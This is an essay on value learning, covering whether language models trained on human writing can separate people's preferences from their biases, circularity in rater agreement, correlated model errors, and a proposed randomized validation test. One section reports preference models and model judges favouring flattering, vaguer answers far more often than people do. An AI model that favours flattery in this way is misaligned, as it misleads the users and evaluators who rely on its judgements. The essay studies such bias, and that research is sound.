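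Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an interpreter needs normative assumptions that can't be derived from behaviour. Human writing is full of such assumptions. In novels, advice columns and court reports, people constantly distinguish what someone wanted from what they did in a weak moment. A model trained on this writing has learned how people interpret one another, so it might get round the problem by supplying the missing assumptions without anyone having to list them.

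Armstrong gives the proposal in its simplest form in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He argues that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their whole policy does, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. This argument relies on his and Mindermann's conjecture that the division into preferences and biases that people would endorse is unusually complex. If an AI already understood human concepts, he suggests, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to "take it as roughly true". When a reader asked whether that instruction would lead Armstrong himself to the right assumptions, he said no, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches.

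### What a few labels might unlock

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how this could go well or badly. Programmers give an algorithm a small set of labelled examples, D, such as a description of anchoring with the label "bias". D contains far too little information to separate anyone's preferences from their biases. But there is also a vast literature, D′, which includes psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. In the optimistic scenario, D gives the algorithm a rough idea of what a preference is, which lets it start learning from D′.

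Without a rough idea of this kind, D′ is only more behaviour. The theorem applies to what people write just as it applies to what they buy. One of the simplest explanations of human writing is that everyone is fully rational and produces texts as "speech acts", for their effects, as a dishonest politician makes promises. If the man with the watch writes that he regrets buying it, an algorithm using this explanation will infer that he wrote this because it served his purposes, perhaps by winning his wife's sympathy. It would learn from a psychology journal what psychologists tend to write, but nothing about bias.

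In the pessimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are not enough because preferences and biases don't form two distinct groups. Anchoring, for example, works much like a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The algorithm would form categories that match ours on the labelled examples but misclassify other cases. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, just as a perfect reasoner would still misclassify pictures if its training examples had the wrong labels.

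Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Taken literally, the remark ranks three outcomes. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how warfare has changed since. Asking these questions already requires an understanding of what people want and believe, which the algorithm was meant to get from the text.

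Today's language models can explain anchoring, recognise a metaphor and identify when a politician may be lying, so in familiar cases the optimistic scenario looks much more plausible than it did in 2020. The two scenarios differ mainly over unfamiliar cases, and success in familiar cases is weak evidence about those. Even in the optimistic scenario, the labels give the model access to people's own understanding of preferences. If people share a mistake about one another, a model that learns from them successfully will learn the mistake too.

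### The charge of circularity

Suppose a model concludes that the man gave in to an impulse, and a hundred human raters agree with it. A critic could object that their agreement is circular:

1. Human writing records how people interpret one another, not what they value.
2. Nobody has verified those interpretations.
3. Training combines them in a model without verifying them.
4. Raters who check the model's answers interpret people in the same way as the writers did.
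5. Therefore, the raters' agreement with the model does not show that its answers are correct.

The charge extends Armstrong's 2017 objection that labelling lies "is just asking humans again". In the same essay, *Normative assumptions*, he conceded that everything used to train an AI consists of human answers in some sense, but replied that some ways of asking are better than others. He would first teach a system to recognise people's main emotions and the stories they tell about themselves, and only then let it interpret what they say about their values. He thought people would be more comfortable with the results, but their comfort is also a human judgement.

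Writing records more than interpretations. The man's letter about his brother, for example, contains a fact that his friends did not have. People also write about regretting their own decisions ("I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!") and about what happened next. Someone might praise a new watch on a forum in March and try to sell it there in June.

Sammy Martin, commenting on *Learning human preferences*, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences underlie both, any difference must come from bias. For example, people favour immediate rewards more in their actions than in their stated preferences. Text contains plenty of evidence of both, so a model could learn from the mismatch. The method still needs an assumption about which is less biased, since a man may condemn his own spending because he cares about saving or because thrift sounds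 respectable.

Researchers have checked some interpretations for accuracy. The Castro experiments showed that readers infer too much from an assigned essay, and the studies of patients measured how often relatives are wrong about patients' medical choices. Models learn partly from reports of these experiments, and a model could use them to conclude that a debater's assigned speech reveals little about his opinions, even if every rater thought otherwise. But the experiments concerned political opinions and medical choices, and none separated an impulse from a taste. The literature also contains many more ordinary stories about people than experiments that show where such stories are mistaken.

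A model learns to continue many kinds of text, so it can produce a cynic's reading of the man as well as a sympathetic one, not just the most common reading. It also learns what tends to happen after a purchase like his, which gives it some independent evidence about his policy. However, when a writer has misunderstood a person, the model has to reproduce the misunderstanding to predict the next sentence, so learning to predict that text does not push it towards the truth about the person.

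Raters who approve of a model's attributions show that it has learned how people interpret one another, but not that people do this correctly. Similarly, if a model were trained on astrology books, a panel of astrologers could find mistakes in its horoscopes, and their approval would be good evidence that it had learned astrology, but not that the planets affect anyone's career.

How much this circularity matters depends on the role agreement plays. If agreement is the *standard* of correctness, the circularity is harmless, because the model has learned from the people whose reading makes an attribution correct, just as a foreigner can learn table manners from the people of a country. If agreement is only *evidence*, the hundred raters add little, because their habits of interpretation had already shaped the model's answer. If we treat the shared reading as a workable substitute, a model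 could be a cheap way to predict what most people would say, provided its predictions are accurate.

### How thermometers were calibrated without a standard

The developers of early thermometers faced a similar circular problem. They couldn't check whether a thermometer was accurate without knowing the temperature, which they needed a thermometer to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls this the problem of coordination.

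NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book of that name by the philosopher Hasok Chang, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 when water freezes and 100 when it boils, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. Similarly, different ways of interpreting people might all lead to the same answer about a man who turns red and throws a punch, but to different answers about a man who buys a watch.

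Chang explains how scientists made progress through *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the last and also corrects it. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) describes the early stages. People began with their own sensations of heat and noticed that fluids expand roughly as things feel hotter, which gave them a reason to trust instruments that show a fluid expanding. The instruments then showed that some sensations were wrong, because caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel colder then. A defender of language models could hope that later methods will similarly start from people's readings of one another and correct them.

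Agreement was an important part of working out how to measure high temperatures. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood began measuring the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. By his conversion to Fahrenheit, silver melts at 4,717 degrees. Other methods, which used melting ice, expanding metal or air, or the time an object took to cool, put silver's melting point between 1,000 and 2,233 degrees. According to NYU, Chang thinks each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other". Their figures were also much closer to the modern one, about 1,760 degrees.

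These methods could go wrong for different reasons, since nothing that makes clay shrink unevenly would also distort the melting of ice. Isaac thinks that agreement between methods with different theoretical assumptions is strong evidence of a fact in the world. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the electric charge on oil drops, and treated the jiggling only as a source of noise. Others used the light from hot objects or the blue of the sky, and the results agreed closely.

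Isaac adds that this agreement supports the value of the constant more directly than it supports the existence of particles, which all the methods assumed. The same limit applies when his argument is used for values. If every method assumes that people mostly pursue what they care about, agreement between the methods can't confirm that assumption. Isaac's argument also covers only measurements on a scale with distances, so it might apply to how many pounds the watch is worth to the man but not to whether the purchase was an impulse. Chang claims less than Isaac. He judges progress by how well a practice achieves its own goals and coheres with other knowledge, and he doesn't think it means getting closer to the truth.

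### What could correct our readings of values

A method that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the man would be like another kind of thermometer. *Sensory Measurements* (Barwich and Chang, 2015) gives an example from research on smell. The usual tests ask people to identify odours, so a poor score may reflect trouble with words. Another test measures how people's sniffing changes in response to a bad smell. If someone sniffs less at an odour they cannot name, researchers can conclude that they detect it.

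Researchers could try to do the same for values. They could ask people what they want after time to reflect, and see whether they pay to restrict their own future choices or choose differently once they know more. These methods have different weaknesses. A proud man may deny that he regrets the watch but still ask his bank to lock his savings account. If all three methods indicated that he cared more about saving, their agreement would be much better evidence than agreement among three panels of raters. This conclusion would still depend on the assumption that people's considered choices reflect their values better than their hasty ones.

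The process may not go as well as it did for temperature. Barwich and Chang quote the philosopher Eran Tal, who doubts that repeated correction could settle whether questionnaires about well-being measure the right thing. They are more hopeful about measuring sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism by Anna Alexandrova, who says that happiness researchers often avoid developing a theory of happiness and rely on respondents' everyday beliefs. The researchers then have nothing with which to correct those beliefs.

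Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to validate a measure of this kind without a human standard. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, they scored 49 language models on emotional support, including whether they know when not to give advice. They argue that human raters agree too little on such questions to serve as a standard, with correlations of about .45. Instead, they use three "certificates": judges from different model families must agree, the findings must recur with other judges, and the scores must reproduce a known ordering of older and newer models. They acknowledge that the first two certificates use the same five model judges and are not fully independent. They also tested the measure on models built to behave in particular ways, and 13 of 16 predictions were confirmed. This is a better check because the answers were known.

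But whether someone in distress wants advice depends on the person. In the main study, another language model played that person, so nobody could say that they had wanted advice after all. The judges' agreement may show that they share a conception of good support, but it doesn't show that this conception suits the people who need support.

### Several models are not several witnesses

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so asking models from different companies may not provide the variety that thermometers had. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, counting only the questions that both models got wrong. In a set of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60%.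 In another set of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this similarity may occur because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, or because the answer key is wrong. The models still wouldn't be independent in either case. If a question about the man's motives has a plausible wrong answer, more accurate models may be more likely to all choose it.

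These shared mistakes also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. Human raters who grade a model's interpretations of other people would likewise count its mistakes as correct whenever they shared them.

*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) used five language models from five companies to judge how complex a set of decisions was. Their agreement was .997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper says this shows "consistency rather than correctness", but also argues that judges from such different companies are not merely sharing the bias of one model family. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using models from different companies protects against shared bias less than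 this argument implies.

Agreement among models can be a very good guide to accuracy when most of them are right. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four models, each in two modes, could tell which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. The more often a model agreed with the consensus, the more accurate it was, with a correlation of .998. But on one chart every symbol pointed right, and the models tended to answer "right" whichever way a symbol pointed. The paper warns that consensus and accuracy would match on that chart for the wrong reason, which the researchers could detect because they had the charts to check the answers against.

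Models can also agree about matters on which people really differ. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) asked 72 Americans and eight language models to imagine situations from a set of 270, each with a named emotion such as guilt, and rate them on 17 scales, such as how pleasant they were and how much effort they took. Agreement among the people was modest, at .441 for the average of about four ratings. Some of the disagreement reflected consistent differences between people, because the ways individuals differed in half of the situations largely recurred in the other half, with a correlation of .66.

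The models' pictures of each emotion were more alike than those of randomly formed groups of people. Models from the same family were not significantly closer to each other than models from different families, so the paper suggests the cause may be their shared training text. A panel of these models would look more reliable than a panel of people, but part of that reliability would come from leaving out differences between individuals. If the man with the watch feels guilt in an unusual way, the models are likely to agree on a description that fits other people better than it fits him.

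### When models depart from their raters

Models do not always learn people's judgements faithfully. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied preference models, which developers use to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each pair of answers in a sample, and the preference models' choices conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Language models acting as evaluators chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

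Some of this disagreement seems to come from small tendencies in the human labels. In the training data for one group of models, people preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained any. Models trained on these data then disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon. Extra training on examples that penalised such features reduced the overall rate of disagreement to 32.5%.

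Checking a model against human raters is worthwhile because many models would fail. If agreement is the standard of correctness, a model is wrong wherever it departs from the majority, but if agreement is only evidence, a departure could be a mistake or an improvement. Favoring flattery would be a mistake, while declining to infer a writer's opinion from an assigned essay could be an improvement. Both would lower the model's agreement with raters.

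### Rater agreement as ground truth

Machine learning researchers often measure how much their raters agree and then treat the consensus as the correct answer. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, altered a model's internal activity to make its sentences more joyful or more angry. Three people rated 80 sentences for emotional tone and coherence. Their agreement was .953 for tone and .858 for coherence, which the paper describes as "justifying the use of consensus scores".

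The inference is reasonable here, because Choi and Weber wanted to know how the sentences sounded to people. Readers who agree that a sentence sounds angry can hardly all be wrong about how it sounds to them, although three acquaintances of the researchers may not represent readers in general. The same figure would be much weaker evidence of whether the writer was angry, or of what the writer wanted.

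Other papers draw wider or narrower conclusions from similar levels of agreement. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. Three raters agreed closely on whether the source documents supported its answers, and the paper concludes that their consensus is "a stable reference" for testing a model that makes the same judgments. Agreement does show stability, and someone could still check the consensus against the documents. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently rated the suicide risk in 20 online posts and agreed even more closely. The paper claims only that clinicians other than the author can understand the rating instructions.

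Averaging can also make weak agreement look strong. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), people rated how far political texts appealed to evidence. The reliability of a single rater was only .14, but that of the averaged ratings was .62. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, each with reliability r, gives this figure for ten raters:

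k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) = 10 × 0.14 / (1 + 9 × 0.14) ≈ 0.62

With a hundred raters, the reliability of their average would be .94, although none of them would understand the texts any better. Errors that the raters share also raise the reliability the formula gives. If all the raters assumed that texts with numbers in them appealed to evidence, their average would be more reliable, whether or not the assumption was true.

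A simple improvement is to record every interpreter's answer rather than only the majority label. If six of ten friends call the watch an impulse and four call it a taste, the majority label is "impulse", just as it would be if all ten had agreed, so a model trained on such labels cannot learn that the first case was much less clear. Recording who gave each answer also lets researchers find out whether the four had something in common, such as having seen the letter.

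Human raters often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. Model judges matched the most popular label more often when more people had chosen it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found only partial consensus on between 29% and 60% of the items in three sets of human ratings. Sorting items by consensus also shows where a model falls short. When GPT-4-turbo judged summaries of computer code, it did significantly worse than a human rater even on the items where the raters agreed most, so the difficulty of the items does not explain the gap.

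Keeping disagreement in the labels preserves a minority reading that may be right, but it doesn't help when there is no minority, as when all the friends misread the man in the same way.

### A test that the model could fail

To detect a mistake that a model shares with all its raters, researchers need cases whose answers don't come from anyone's reading. The Castro experiments suggest one way to produce them. Researchers could give 400 volunteers £50 each and toss a coin to decide who should spend it on a treat and who should save it. Raters and the model would learn about the toss, see what each volunteer did and estimate, from 0 to 100, how much that person had valued saving that morning. The toss cannot have affected what people valued before it happened. For accurate interpreters, therefore,

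average estimate for those told to spend ≈ average estimate for those told to save

This holds even if some volunteers refuse, as long as the researchers keep them in the group the coin assigned them to. Accurate interpreters would give higher estimates to people who refused to spend and slightly lower ones to people who complied, and the differences would cancel out. If people's values have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 points between the groups. If every rater and the model put the savers 15 points higher, the model would fail the test despite matching its raters perfectly.

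As with the Castro essays, the coin toss can't be used to check a reading of one person, and it doesn't cover choices that people make freely. A second part of the test could use real purchases made after the model's training ended, so that the model could not have read about them. Before shopping, participants would say whether they wanted the shop to hold any expensive purchase for a day, and would write in a sealed note what they already planned to buy and why. A month later, the researchers would offer a full refund. They would count a purchase as an impulse if the buyer had asked for the hold, had not planned to buy the item and took the refund. They would count it as something the buyer valued if the buyer had declined the hold, had planned to buy the item and turned down the refund. They would leave mixed cases unscored. Raters and the model would see only an ordinary description of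 the buyer and the purchase.

The important score would be the model's accuracy on purchases where all the raters agreed. Suppose the records contradicted the raters on 60 of 300 such purchases. A model that always matched the raters would have perfect agreement but be right only 80% of the time. To do better, a model would have to disagree with the raters in cases where they were wrong. That would be evidence that it had learned more from human writing than the raters' own way of reading people.

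This answer key assumes that what people choose before and after a purchase reflects their values better than what they choose in the shop. That assumption is normative, and the researchers would have to state it before seeing any results. A critic who thinks that people show what they really want when tempted could reject the key, and therefore the model's score on the purchases. The critic would still have to accept the result of the coin toss, which does not depend on that assumption.
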